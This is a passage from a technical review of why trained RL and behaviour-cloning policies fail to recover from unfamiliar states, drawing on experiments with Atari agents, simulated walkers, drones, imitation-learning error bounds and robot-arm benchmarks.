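The clearest case of memorisation is the Brute, an algorithm that replays a fixed list of button presses in Atari games. Most trained policies are less extreme, because they react to what they observe and can often correct small disturbances. But they may still have memorised their trajectories in a weaker sense, in that their actions are right in the states they usually visit but don't come from a rule that would also be right in similar states.

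An agent can memorise its trajectories in *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player traces the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. Suppose the player always starts in the same place and the enemies always move in the same way. One agent heads for the nearest unfilled line that no enemy is approaching. Another has linked each screen it usually sees to a direction. If both make the same moves from the usual start, they get the same score, so training doesn't favour either. But if someone fills in a distant line before the game begins, the first agent can still play well, while the second sees a screen it hasn't linked to any direction.

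According to the first explanation, training has almost no influence on how a policy behaves in states it doesn't visit. The second adds the claim that, without this influence, networks tend to learn the narrow rule. Whether they do may depend on the network's design and size and on how varied its experience is, so only experiments can settle it.

### One filled line in *Amidar*

In 2018, Witty and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, which estimated the return of each possible action from the four most recent frames and chose the action with the highest estimate. Its score stopped improving after about 50 million moves. The player always started in the same place and the five enemies followed a fixed timetable, so the game itself contained no randomness.

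Witty and colleagues then tested the agent in the altered versions of the game described earlier. The changes were small, such as filling in at most four of the board's 88 line segments or shifting one enemy by up to 20 steps along its path. None of these situations can arise from the normal start, so the agent had never practised in them.

The agent did worst when the player started in a different place or when some lines were already filled in. It then mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had traced any lines. Filling in one segment cut its reward about tenfold, even though this left less of the board to complete. Neither change made the game itself much harder, since fresh agents earned 90 per cent of the original agent's usual reward with random starts and 77 per cent with filled lines.

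The network seems to have represented these boards as very different from those in training. In the normal game, its estimates of future reward were too high about as often as they were too low. In the altered games they were always too high, and the errors were largest where the agent scored worst. Witty and colleagues also found that the changes that hurt the agent's performance most, though small on the screen, produced activity in the network's last layer that was far from any seen in training.

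Attempts to make the agent more general gave mixed support to the memorisation account. Training until the score levelled off made the agent slightly worse at the altered games than stopping earlier, which is expected if late training only refines a narrow rule. Halving the size of the fully connected layers helped somewhat, perhaps because a smaller network has less room for special cases. The largest gain came from making practice more varied by starting each training game with 50 random moves. This almost doubled the agent's reward in the altered games and in positions taken from human play.

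Random moves before play begins can't fill in a distant line, so the altered games were still new to this agent. It did better in them because it had practised in other states. The original agent's narrow rule was therefore not inevitable given the network's design.

### Later tests in Atari games and drone racing

The 2018 experiments used an older type of agent and a single game without randomness, which makes memorising unusually easy. Later work found similar weaknesses in a wider range of agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of agent on 17 Atari games and about 30 altered versions. These agents had trained with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous move, so a fixed list of moves would not have worked.

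Most of the changes made the games easier. In *Freeway*, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the altered version the cars stand still. Yet every kind of agent did markedly worse over the altered games as a whole. In a separate study, 128 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and adapted far better than the agents. The drop also depended on the network. IMPALA, an algorithm with a more complex network than the other standard agents, still scored above human level on average in the altered games.

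Blüml and colleagues blame shortcuts, which are rules based on a cue that usually accompanies the right one. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier research had found that agents use the paddle to judge where the ball is. When the paddle behaves differently, the agents' scores fall. A shortcut differs somewhat from a memorised trajectory because it can work in many positions as long as the cue is reliable. Several of the changes also alter how the game works, so they test more than recovery.

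Drone racing offers a closer example of a memorised trajectory. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained on a single figure-of-eight track and added a gate on the path it already flew. The drone didn't need to change course, yet it became unstable after passing the new gate and crashed. Another policy was trained on a different track, where the first turn was to the right. On a new track it still turned right, which was wrong there, and crashed.

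Green and colleagues conclude that such policies "effectively memorize a single trajectory". The drone had flown this path many times, so a lack of flying practice probably didn't cause the first crash. However, the policy's input includes the positions of the next two gates, and the extra gate changed these, so the policy received unfamiliar input even though the drone was in a familiar place at a familiar speed.

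The two crashes are single demonstrations, but Green and colleagues also measured success on a wider set of new tracks. Policies trained on one track had a success rate of 0.0 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for a policy trained on many. As in *Amidar*, more varied training led to a broader rule.

### Handing a robot from one agent to another

A new gate or a filled line changes the task a little, but the relay evaluation that Lan and colleagues introduced in 2023 changes only the state in which the agent takes over. They used four simulated robots: the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid, which has the most complicated body to balance.

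Each of the 160 agents was trained with one of three standard algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC) or with a version of PPO designed to withstand disturbed observations. Each agent took over from each of the others that controlled the same robot, and it passed if it went 500 steps without the simulator ending the episode. The simulator usually ends an episode because the robot has fallen.

The table gives the average failure rates, in per cent, when both agents had trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds.

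| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, others' states | TD3, own states | TD3, others' states | PPO, own states | PPO, others' states |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 38.0 | 0.62 | 60.5 | 3.9 | 81.6 |
| Walker2d | 0.78 | 26.9 | 0.31 | 36.9 | 0.00 | 70.1 |
| Hopper | 0.37 | 32.6 | 0.53 | 19.8 | 0.85 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 0.63 | 2.7 | 1.11 | 10.0 | 1.03 | 3.5 |

On Humanoid, PPO agents failed 3.9 per cent of the time in their own runs and 81.6 per cent of the time from other PPO agents' states. The corresponding rates for SAC agents were lower, at 0.92 and 38.0 per cent. Lan and colleagues think this is because SAC rewards agents for keeping their actions varied, which encourages exploration. The reported spread around the 38.0 per cent is 33.9 points, so some SAC agents must have coped well with some other agents' states, while others failed most of the time.

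An overly strict definition of falling does not explain the high failure rates. Lan and colleagues checked this by letting the SAC agents on Humanoid continue after the simulator would normally have stopped them. From other SAC agents' states, 32.5 per cent of the runs still earned less than 1,500, although the expected return was above 2,800. Most failures also came soon after the takeover, with 30.7 per cent of the attempts failing within 100 steps.

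A policy's relay failure rate also depends on which strangers it takes over from. When the strangers were the best ten of 40 SAC agents trained with random settings, the SAC agents under test failed only 16.6 per cent of the time on Humanoid. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of these strangers ran more slowly, which would make it easier to take over from them.

Ant is the exception among the four robots, since no combination of algorithms had an average failure rate above 10 per cent on it. Lan and colleagues attribute this to its four legs, which make it hard to tip over. The pass criterion also keeps the failure rate low, because an Ant that stood still for 500 steps would pass.

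Training against disturbed observations gave uneven protection. When taking over from ordinary PPO agents, agents trained this way failed 63.2 per cent of the time on Humanoid, compared with 81.6 per cent for ordinary PPO agents, and 36.8 per cent on Hopper, compared with 56.5 per cent. On Walker2d they did slightly worse than ordinary agents, at 75.1 against 70.1 per cent. This training prepares an agent for small errors in what it observes, whereas an agent taking over from another starts with the body actually in a different position.

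### Separate postures fit both explanations

Lan and colleagues watched SAC agents run on Humanoid to find out why they failed. Each agent kept its upper body in a fixed posture, but the posture and way of balancing varied between agents. An agent that took over from another had to bring the body into its own posture without letting it fall.

Lan and colleagues also sampled thousands of states from six Humanoid agents and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar states close together in two dimensions. The six agents' states formed separate groups with almost no overlap, even when two agents had trained with the same algorithm. The result was the same for the other robots. The researchers infer that the agents may have memorised a small set of actions for the states they had met, without learning general concepts such as balance.

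This evidence fits the first explanation equally well. An agent that never visits other agents' postures gets no practice in them, which could make it fall there. The map shows that the test states were unfamiliar but not why the agents failed in them. The Ant agents' states were separate too, yet those agents rarely failed, so separate states are not enough to cause failure. How easily the body falls also matters. t-SNE also distorts distances, so the gaps on the map don't show how much the postures differ.

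The agents' value estimates give a little more evidence. SAC trains a network to estimate the return of each action, and Lan and colleagues recorded this estimate at the moment of takeover. When the strangers were other SAC agents, the average estimates were as follows.

| Robot | Where the agent then failed | Where it then passed | In its own runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid | 103 | 305 | 590 |
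| Walker2d | 298 | 394 | 522 |
| Hopper | 337 | 355 | 363 |

The estimate was lower when the agent was about to fail, clearly on Humanoid but only slightly on Hopper. It does not reliably predict failure, because the values vary widely within each group. It was also too low for agents that succeeded. On Humanoid, these agents earned about as much as the strangers did from similar states, although their estimates were only about half the usual level.

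In *Amidar*, by contrast, the estimates in unfamiliar states were too high. The two findings are compatible, since an estimate can fall and still be too high, and the agents and tasks were very different. But on Humanoid, the estimates were lower for dangerous postures than for safe ones, which is hard to explain if the agents had learned nothing beyond their own path. Their value networks may have learned the difference from falls early in training, even though their policies had not learned how to prevent those falls.

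### Moving only the start

In a gridworld experiment from June 2026, Wibowo and colleagues changed only the start position. The agent had to reach a fixed goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten fixed obstacles. It started on the bottom side for 250 episodes, then on the right side for 150. They ran the experiment five times with each of three algorithms, a deep Q-network (DQN) and the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO. The table shows average success rates in per cent, measured as a running average over 50 episodes.

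| Method | Before the move | Average after the move | Lowest point | At the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 95.8 | 55.3 | 29.2 | 48.4 |
| A2C | 81.3 | 72.4 | 57.6 | 80.8 |
| PPO | 73.3 | 59.3 | 33.2 | 62.4 |

DQN had the highest success rate before the move and the largest drop after it. The comparison runs imply that, without the move, it would have succeeded in about 99 per cent of the same 150 episodes. A2C's success rate dropped much less and had almost fully recovered by the end.

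The agents kept learning after the move, so these averages reflect both how well the old policy coped and how quickly the agent learned a new one. The first episode after the move tests the old policy alone. In a running average over 50 episodes, replacing one success with a failure lowers the rate by two percentage points. DQN's rate, averaged over the five runs, fell by exactly two points after that episode, so it failed its first attempt from the new side in all five runs. For A2C and PPO the drop was 0.4 points, equivalent to one lost success in five runs. With so few attempts, this only hints that DQN's policy was the narrowest.

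Memorisation and a lack of practice may not fully explain the failure. The agent sees only the cells around it, so two open areas can look identical but require different moves. A policy that acts only on its current view can't choose the right move in both. DQN's recovery may also have been slowed because it learns from stored experience, much of which came from the old start.

Freezing the policy before changing its start removes the effect of further learning. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test of this kind in BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions. The test first runs a pretrained policy 100 times to find the rooms it can reach, then places a further-trained policy at ten random positions in each of those rooms and counts only its first attempt from each position. Like the earlier gridworld experiment, this test shows how far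 a policy's competence extends, but not whether practice or memorisation set the limit.

### An experiment that would separate them

A trainer could separate the two explanations by letting a policy practise from some unfamiliar states and then testing it from others nearby. For example, a Humanoid agent could practise from a hundred new postures while the trainer records every state it visits. The trainer would then test it from postures that lie between those hundred and that it never visited in training. If the agent recovers from these too, the network was able to generalise and only lacked suitable practice. If it recovers from the hundred but still falls from the postures in between, it has memorised again and would need to practise from each new posture separately.

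Lan and colleagues trained new agents with extra episodes that began in stored states from the agents' own earlier runs. These agents passed in many areas of the map that the stored states did not cover. Lan and colleagues conclude that the agents had become more general. If so, the ordinary agents' narrowness was not a fixed limit of the network. But the researchers stored only the more promising states, so the agents may have visited some of the uncovered areas during training without those visits appearing on the map.

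Another approach is to change the network rather than the training tasks. If memorisation matters separately from practice, a change that discourages narrow rules should improve recovery without any new starting states. The smaller layers in *Amidar* had this effect to some degree. In drone racing, Green and colleagues found that a small penalty on large network weights improved performance on new tracks, while larger penalties made it worse or destabilised training. These results support a separate role for the network but don't isolate it, because a policy that behaves differently during training also collects different experience.

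The gains from 50 random moves in *Amidar* and from many tracks in drone racing suggest that memorisation results largely from narrow experience. If so, the two explanations describe different stages of the same process. The variety of practice also matters as well as its amount, because a policy could repeat one recovery thousands of times and still learn only that recovery.

Keeping old experience doesn't seem to be enough. SAC learns from a store that normally holds the latest million steps, so an agent gradually loses the data from its clumsy early attempts. When Lan and colleagues kept all three million steps, the failure rate from other SAC agents' states fell only from 38.0 to 34.1 per cent on Humanoid, and rose from 26.9 to 41.3 per cent on Walker2d. This counts against the idea that agents fail mainly because they have lost their early data. It counts less against the practice explanation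 as a whole, because old records show what an earlier policy did in those states, not whether the current policy's actions would work there.

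## Third explanation: training tasks and demonstrations leave recovery out

The third explanation is that the training material leaves out recovery. This material consists of a task's starting states, rewards and stopping rules, or the recorded demonstrations that a policy copies. If none of it covers recovery, a policy can perform perfectly on it and still fail to recover from a push.

This explanation overlaps with the practice explanation, because a policy can't practise what its task excludes. But in the practice explanation, recoveries become rare only as the policy improves, and training then gives them little weight. If the trainer excluded recoveries from the start, even a better learning algorithm would not find them.

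### Episodes that end at a fall

The standard walking benchmark has a narrow range of starting states, and the simulator ends the episode as soon as the walker falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues say the benchmarks use both features to shape the robot's behaviour. Ending the episode penalizes a fall because the walker loses all the reward it could still have earned.

Ending the episode at a fall also excludes what happens afterward from the task. A policy that would get up earns the same return as one that would lie still, because neither gets to act after the fall. The return therefore gives even a perfect algorithm with unlimited experience no basis for favoring the policy that would get up.

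The walker falls often early in training, but it gets no practice at getting up because each fall ends the episode. Suppose an untrained walker falls after 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Without the stopping rule, it would spend the other 980 steps on the ground, trying different movements.

Early termination can't be the only cause, though. The simulated swimmer has no early-termination rule, yet a swimmer trained in the usual way can't turn back when someone changes its heading. It trained from a narrow range of starting states, so it never had to learn to turn.

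Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their policies with a natural policy gradient, which reweights rare states, but this can't help when the task provides no data from those states.

### Three ways to train the same robots

Rajeswaran and colleagues then redesigned the tasks. In some episodes the walker began face down, while the swimmer and the four-legged ant began with random headings. No episode ended early. They also changed physical properties such as the robots' mass and strength, partly to make the movements look more realistic.

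The reward changed too. For the walker and the one-legged hopper, it became

$$r = v_x - 3\,(p_z-p_z^{\text{des}})^2 - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where v_x is the forward speed, p_z the height of the torso, p_z^des the desired height and a the torques. A walker whose torso is one metre too low loses as much reward per step as it would earn by moving at three metres per second. The penalty shrinks as the torso rises, so the walker gets partial credit for getting halfway up. The swimmer likewise lost a little reward for facing the wrong way.

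To find out which changes mattered, they compared three ways of training. One kept early termination, another removed it but kept the narrow starts, and the last used varied starts. The swimmer has no termination rule, so they compared only narrow and varied starts for it.

In the test, all agents began with the same positions and speeds. The experimenters pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second along their direction of movement, and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees to either side. None of the agents had met such disturbances in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured how far each agent travelled, and found that training from varied starts was important for the best results. The hopper also learned to get up and go back to hopping.

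The comparison supports the view that the training task caused the failure, but the practice explanation could also account for the result, because varied starts change the task and provide practice at the same time. The comparison also doesn't show how much the new reward helped the walker learn to get up. A walker that starts on the ground but earns reward only for forward speed might take much longer to learn to stand.

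### Linear policies can get up too

If large networks fail to recover because they lack capacity, much simpler policies should do even worse. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained *linear policies*, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the robot's joint positions, speeds and other observations, plus a constant and some random noise. They also trained policies that pass the observations through several hundred fixed random functions and take a weighted sum of the results.

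On the standard walking task, the linear policy scored 5,234, the policy with random functions 5,867, and a previously published neural network 5,594. On the redesigned task, a policy with 500 random functions did best and a neural network came next. The linear policy could also get up from the ground and move forward, but its gait was less efficient.

A linear policy can therefore produce both getting up and some kind of walking, so a shortage of parameters can hardly explain why larger networks fail after standard training. The result also complicates the memorisation account, because the simple policies trained on the standard tasks were brittle too, and a linear policy cannot store a list of special cases. A rule fitted to a narrow range of states can fail outside that range without memorising individual states.

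Capacity did affect gait quality. The linear walker's poorer gait may be an example of the trade-off between different starts that Kakade and Langford warned about.

### Demonstrations with few mistakes

*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. It uses no reward.

Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few corrections. A driver who stays in the lane never shows how to return from the verge. A policy that copies this driver will sometimes steer slightly wrong, and may then reach a position the recordings don't cover. Its next action is likely to be worse, which can take it further from the recorded states.

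Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem for a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let J be a policy's expected total cost and π^E the expert. Let ε be the average probability that the clone π chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. Then

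$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{E})+T^{2}\varepsilon .$$

The bound is easy to derive when the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until its first mistake, the clone passes through the same states as the expert and incurs the same costs. The probability that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the probabilities at all T steps, which is Tε. After a mistake, its cost is at most 1 per step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε per step and T²ε over all T steps.

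Suppose the task has 100 steps and the chance of a mistake is 0.001 at each one. If the policy never recovers, a mistake at the first step makes all 100 steps wrong, a mistake at the second makes 99 wrong, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. This slightly overcounts runs with more than one mistake, and the exact figure is 4.9. If the policy recovers after one step, each mistake makes only one step wrong, and the expected number is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1.

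| Steps in the task | Never recovers | Recovers in ten steps | Recovers in one step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4.9 | about 1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | about 2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | about 10 | 1 |

When the task doubles from 100 to 200 steps, the total error nearly quadruples for the policy that never recovers but only doubles for the others. At 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, because the total can't exceed 1,000.

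For 100 steps, the theorem's upper bound on the cost is 10, about twice the figure in the table, because ε is only an average over the steps. If all the mistakes happen at the first step, the probability of a mistake there is 0.1 and each one adds 100 to the cost, which gives an expected cost of 10. Ross and Bagnell found a problem in which the extra cost grows this way, so the bound can't be improved in general.

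### What it takes to avoid the quadratic cost

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. If a mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and the clone makes mistakes with probability ε in the states it visits itself, then the clone's extra cost is at most uTε.

The quantity u depends on the task and the expert, and it is small whenever the expert could get back on course within a few steps. The error rate in the clone's own states depends on its training. Ordinary demonstrations help keep errors low only in the expert's states, so a clone could make one mistake in a thousand steps there and a mistake at almost every step after leaving them. Its total error would then grow quadratically with the length of the task, even though an expert could have recovered in one step. To lower the error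 rate in the clone's own states, the trainer needs to know what the expert would do there, and Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm collects that information.

Many robot tests record only whether the robot completed the task, rather than adding a penalty at every step. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) explains that the bound then falls from T²ε to Tε, because a failed run counts only once, at the end. In the 100-step example, the clone makes at least one mistake in 9.5 per cent of runs. Even if every mistake makes the run fail, the clone succeeds in the other 90.5 per cent. A policy can therefore succeed in 90 per cent of runs from the usual start without being able to recover at all.

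Corrections can't always help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning, even if it can query the expert during training. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) gives a short version of the calculation. With |S| states and N demonstrations, the learner has about a |S|/N chance at each step of being in a state the demonstrations don't cover. If each resulting mistake ruins the rest of a run of T steps, the total loss is about |S|T²/N. The expert's advice helps little when a mistake can't be undone, so missing corrections explain failures only in states where recovery is possible.

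### Why longer tasks need not be harder to copy

Ross and Bagnell took the error rate ε as given. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra studied how the clone's performance depends on the number of demonstrations. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, restate their result. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, the clone's shortfall is at most of order

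$$\frac{T\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies among which the trainer chooses. The total reward can be as large as T, so the shortfall as a share of the possible reward does not grow with the task's length. For an expert that acts partly at random, the bound is of order T√(log|Π|/n), which also grows only in proportion to T.

The result's two main assumptions are that the set Π contains the expert's policy and that training minimises the *log loss*, which means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

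The analysis treats a whole run as one example. With n demonstrations, the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run is of order log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. This chance doesn't grow with the length of the run, because longer demonstrations give the clone more steps from which to learn the same rule, so its error per step falls.

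Suppose the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent per run. In a task of 100 steps, that is about 0.001 per step, and a clone that never recovers loses about 5 steps on average. In a task of 200 steps, it is about 0.0005 per step, and the clone loses about 10. Doubling the task's length therefore doubles the loss rather than quadrupling it. Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds, but ε is half as large in the longer task. If the policy needs a separate rule for every step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the loss again grows quadratically.

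Foster, Block and Misra's result weakens the argument that cloning must fail on long tasks if the demonstrations lack corrections. But the clone in their analysis does well because it makes few mistakes, not because it learns to correct them. The guarantee covers only runs from the usual start without outside disturbances, so a clone could satisfy it and still have no useful response to a push.

Their assumption about Π may also fail in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on copying an expert that has state information the learner lacks. Behaviour cloning did much worse as tasks got longer, while DAgger's performance depended less on length. Foster, Block and Misra had found little such dependence in similar tasks when the set of policies did contain the expert. The 2025 paper therefore suggests that a mismatch between the expert and the learner's available policies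 may matter more than a shortage of demonstrations. If so, better sensors or a richer policy class might also reduce the drop in performance on long tasks.

### How errors can grow exponentially

The theory is less reassuring for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as torques. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that both earlier analyses need the clone to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. For example, a learner that has to reproduce a smooth curve from n exact points on it can get within about 1/n of the curve, but it will almost never be exactly right at a new point. If every mismatch counts as a full error, ε is 1, and the resulting bound of T² is uninformative because the cost can't exceed T.

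The size of the error is a more sensible measure, but even very small errors can grow. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses two simple systems that produce identical demonstrations. Each system has two coordinates, and the relevant demonstrations vary only one of them. The other, x, is like sideways drift, and the expert keeps it at exactly zero.

A smooth policy's response to a small drift is roughly a fixed number, a, times x. With one choice of constants, and a policy that copies the demonstrations correctly, the drift changes at each step according to one of these rules:

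$$x_{t+1}=(1.4+a)\,x_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{t+1}=(-0.9+a)\,x_t .$$

The expert for the rule with 1.4 could remove any drift in one step by using a = −1.4, and the expert for the rule with −0.9 could do so by using a = 0.9. But the experts never drift, so the right value for each system can't be learned from the demonstrations. For the drift to shrink, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 under the first rule and between −0.1 and 1.9 under the second. These ranges don't overlap, so no single value works for both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the drift grow by 15 per cent a step in either system, so an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

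Both systems are stable if left alone, so a policy that did nothing would be safe. In the system with 1.4, the two coordinates normally keep each other from growing, but the action that the clone copies from the demonstrations removes part of the connection between them. The clone therefore causes the instability by copying the expert correctly in one direction when the demonstrations don't show how the expert would respond in the other.

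Simchowitz and colleagues extend this to a general theorem. For any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy, the error when the policy runs for T steps can be of order 1.05^T times its error in the expert's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. This can happen even when the task is exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially fast, both without any control and under the expert. The theorem also covers policies that include random noise, provided the noise is the same in every state.

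If the system may be unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, the factor becomes 2^T for every type of policy. An error could then grow a millionfold in about 20 steps. All these results assume that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. A learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

These findings are consistent with those of Foster, Block and Misra, who require the clone to match the expert's action probabilities closely. A clone can realistically do this when the actions come from a finite list, such as a language model's tokens, but it cannot when the expert is deterministic and its torques vary smoothly with the state. Rounding the torques to a grid makes exact matches possible, but in the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues describe, the rounding error can grow exponentially.

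### Changing the demonstrations or the policy

The same paper contains the best theoretical support for blaming the demonstrations. If the expert's states are spread widely enough, ordinary cloning with a smooth policy avoids exponential growth in error. The policy's error in use is at most proportional to the length of the task and to its error on the expert's states, plus a term for gaps in the coverage. This holds even if the system is unstable without control, as long as the expert stabilises it. In the example with two systems, a little random drift in the demonstrations would reveal the correct value of a.

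*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops this remedy further. Once the clone fits the demonstrations well enough, its error over a whole run is mostly a constant multiple of its error on those demonstrations.

But changes to the policy can help without any new demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated system of the difficult kind. As training with plain cloning continued, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error in use rose. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better. *Action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the system again, did better still. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system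 was stable and the random errors didn't build up.

Cao and Xie's 2026 analysis brings the two sides of the dispute closer together. They study policies that choose from a finite set of rounded actions and train with the log loss. For an expert whose rounded actions are partly random, the shortfall is at most of order

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+T^{2}\varepsilon_q,$$

where ε_q is the average size of the rounding error. The growth is quadratic at worst, but only under two further conditions. The expert's runs must be stable, so that small differences in the actions have small, fading effects. The policy's action probabilities must also change gradually from one state to the next. A deterministic policy on continuous actions generally fails this condition, because a tiny change in the state reduces the probability of its previous action from one to zero.

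Under these conditions, a clone that has strayed slightly behaves almost as if it were still on the expert's path, and the stable dynamics bring it back. Cao and Xie also propose a method that plans the whole sequence of actions in a learned model of the task, then executes it without observing the real state. This reduces the rounding term from T²ε_q to Tε_q. Neither approach teaches the policy to make corrections, so neither would help a walker that needs active balancing to stay upright.

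Experiments on robot arms suggest that missing corrections are only part of the problem. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated LIBERO tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. They could predict a demonstrator's action better from the camera images ten steps earlier than from the current ones. Policies that chose one action at a time from these delayed images succeeded at least as often as policies with action chunking. The demonstrators' actions evidently depended on more than the current view, so a policy limited to that view couldn't copy them well.

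*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) similarly reports that reducing the build-up of errors only modestly changed the best number of actions to execute before looking again. Whether the demonstrator had acted on the current state alone mattered more. When the demonstrator had not, some failures remained even after human corrections were added. For example, a robot arm kept aligning itself with a table leg without picking it up. The demonstrations in such cases may contain many useful actions but lack the information that explains why the person chose them.

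### What the explanation predicts

If this explanation is right, changing the training material should improve recovery more than changing the network or the algorithm. A small policy trained on varied starts should recover better than a large one trained only on the standard task. More demonstrations of flawless performance should raise the success rate from the usual start but do little for states the demonstrations never reach. Removing early termination should help robots that often fall during training but make no difference to robots that never leave their usual path.

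This explanation accounts better for a robot's failure to get up than for its failure to stay upright. Early termination excludes states on the ground, but it doesn't exclude the upright postures in which Lan and colleagues' robots fell after taking over from one another. Those robots had been rewarded for staying upright throughout training. Similarly, the task in *Amidar* is to trace lines, yet the agent stood still when one line was already filled in. Narrow starts may have left these states out of the training material, but no material can include every state, so the explanation also needs an account of which omitted states a network can handle by generalizing from those it has seen.

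A direct test would vary the training task and the network size separately while holding the amount of training fixed. One could train small and large policies on either the standard walking task or a version with varied starts and no early termination, then compare how often they get up from postures that none of them started from in training. This explanation predicts a large difference between the two tasks and a small one between the two sizes. It would be weakened if the large network recovered well after training only on the standard task, or if both networks still failed after training that included many successful recoveries from similar postures.

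## Do large pretrained models recover without special training?

Developers now usually build robot policies and language-model agents on *pretrained* models, which are large networks trained on broad data before being adapted to a particular task. Language models learn mostly from text, while robot policies may also draw on images, videos and recordings from many different robots. The simulated walkers and the *Amidar* agent were not pretrained, so their failures may not carry over to pretrained models.

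The explanations imply different answers to this question. If a policy fails off its usual path because its experience was narrow, broad pretraining should help a great deal, and recovery should improve with general competence. If it fails because it never practised recovering in this task, or because its demonstrations contain no corrections, a large model may do little better than a small one.

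The cleanest test of pretraining's effect on recovery would compare two copies of one policy, only one of them pretrained, after both had reached the same success rate from the usual start. Researchers have mostly compared finished models that differ in size, data and design, so their results show how well pretrained models recover but not how much of that comes from pretraining.

### Robot arms that start in the middle of a mistake

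Li and colleagues released the RoboRecover benchmark in September 2026. It contains 2,000 scenarios, half on RoboTwin and half on LIBERO, each starting from a replayed mistake. Li and colleagues run six policies on the 200 scenarios per platform that they reserve for testing, and on the same tasks from the usual start. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Platform | Policy | From the usual start | After a mistake |
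|---|---|---:|---:|
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.75 | 59.50 |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.00 | 49.33 |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.33 | 43.20 |
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.33 | 49.83 |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.67 | 33.03 |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.50 | 32.60 |
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.83 | 48.00 |
| LIBERO | Cosmos Policy | 97.83 | 52.10 |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.83 | 54.00 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.17 | 64.40 |
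| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.67 | 46.80 |
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.17 | 37.80 |

Every policy did worse after a mistake. UnifoLM succeeded most often on LIBERO from the usual start, at 98.83 per cent, but recovered only 48.00 per cent of the time. π0.5 recovered most often on LIBERO, at 64.40 per cent, although three other policies beat it from the usual start.

Success from the usual start is thus a poor guide to recovery on LIBERO, but all six policies score between 85 and 99 per cent there, which leaves little room for differences in competence to show. On RoboTwin, where the usual scores range from 34.50 to 83.75 per cent, the rankings for usual success and recovery are much closer. LingBot-VA comes first in both, and SmolVLA and π0.5 come last in both. Being good at a task seems to bring some ability to recover in it.

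The size of the drop depends partly on how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. Their filter removes every state from which the four reference policies nearly always recover. On LIBERO those four average 49 per cent in the final test, near the middle of the permitted range of 10 to 90 per cent. Annotators also discarded any mistake that a policy later corrected by itself. UnifoLM's fall of 51 points is therefore not an estimate of how much an ordinary slip would lower its success rate.

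Taking the scenarios from certain policies' failures also biases the results against those policies. All the RoboTwin states came from failed runs by four of the six policies, which helps explain why those four recovered from only 15 to 20 per cent of their own failures, while the best of the other five policies in each case recovered from 58 to 70 per cent. That best policy was picked after the results were known, but even the average for the five, 45 to 56 per cent, was more than two and a half times the rate of the policy that failed.

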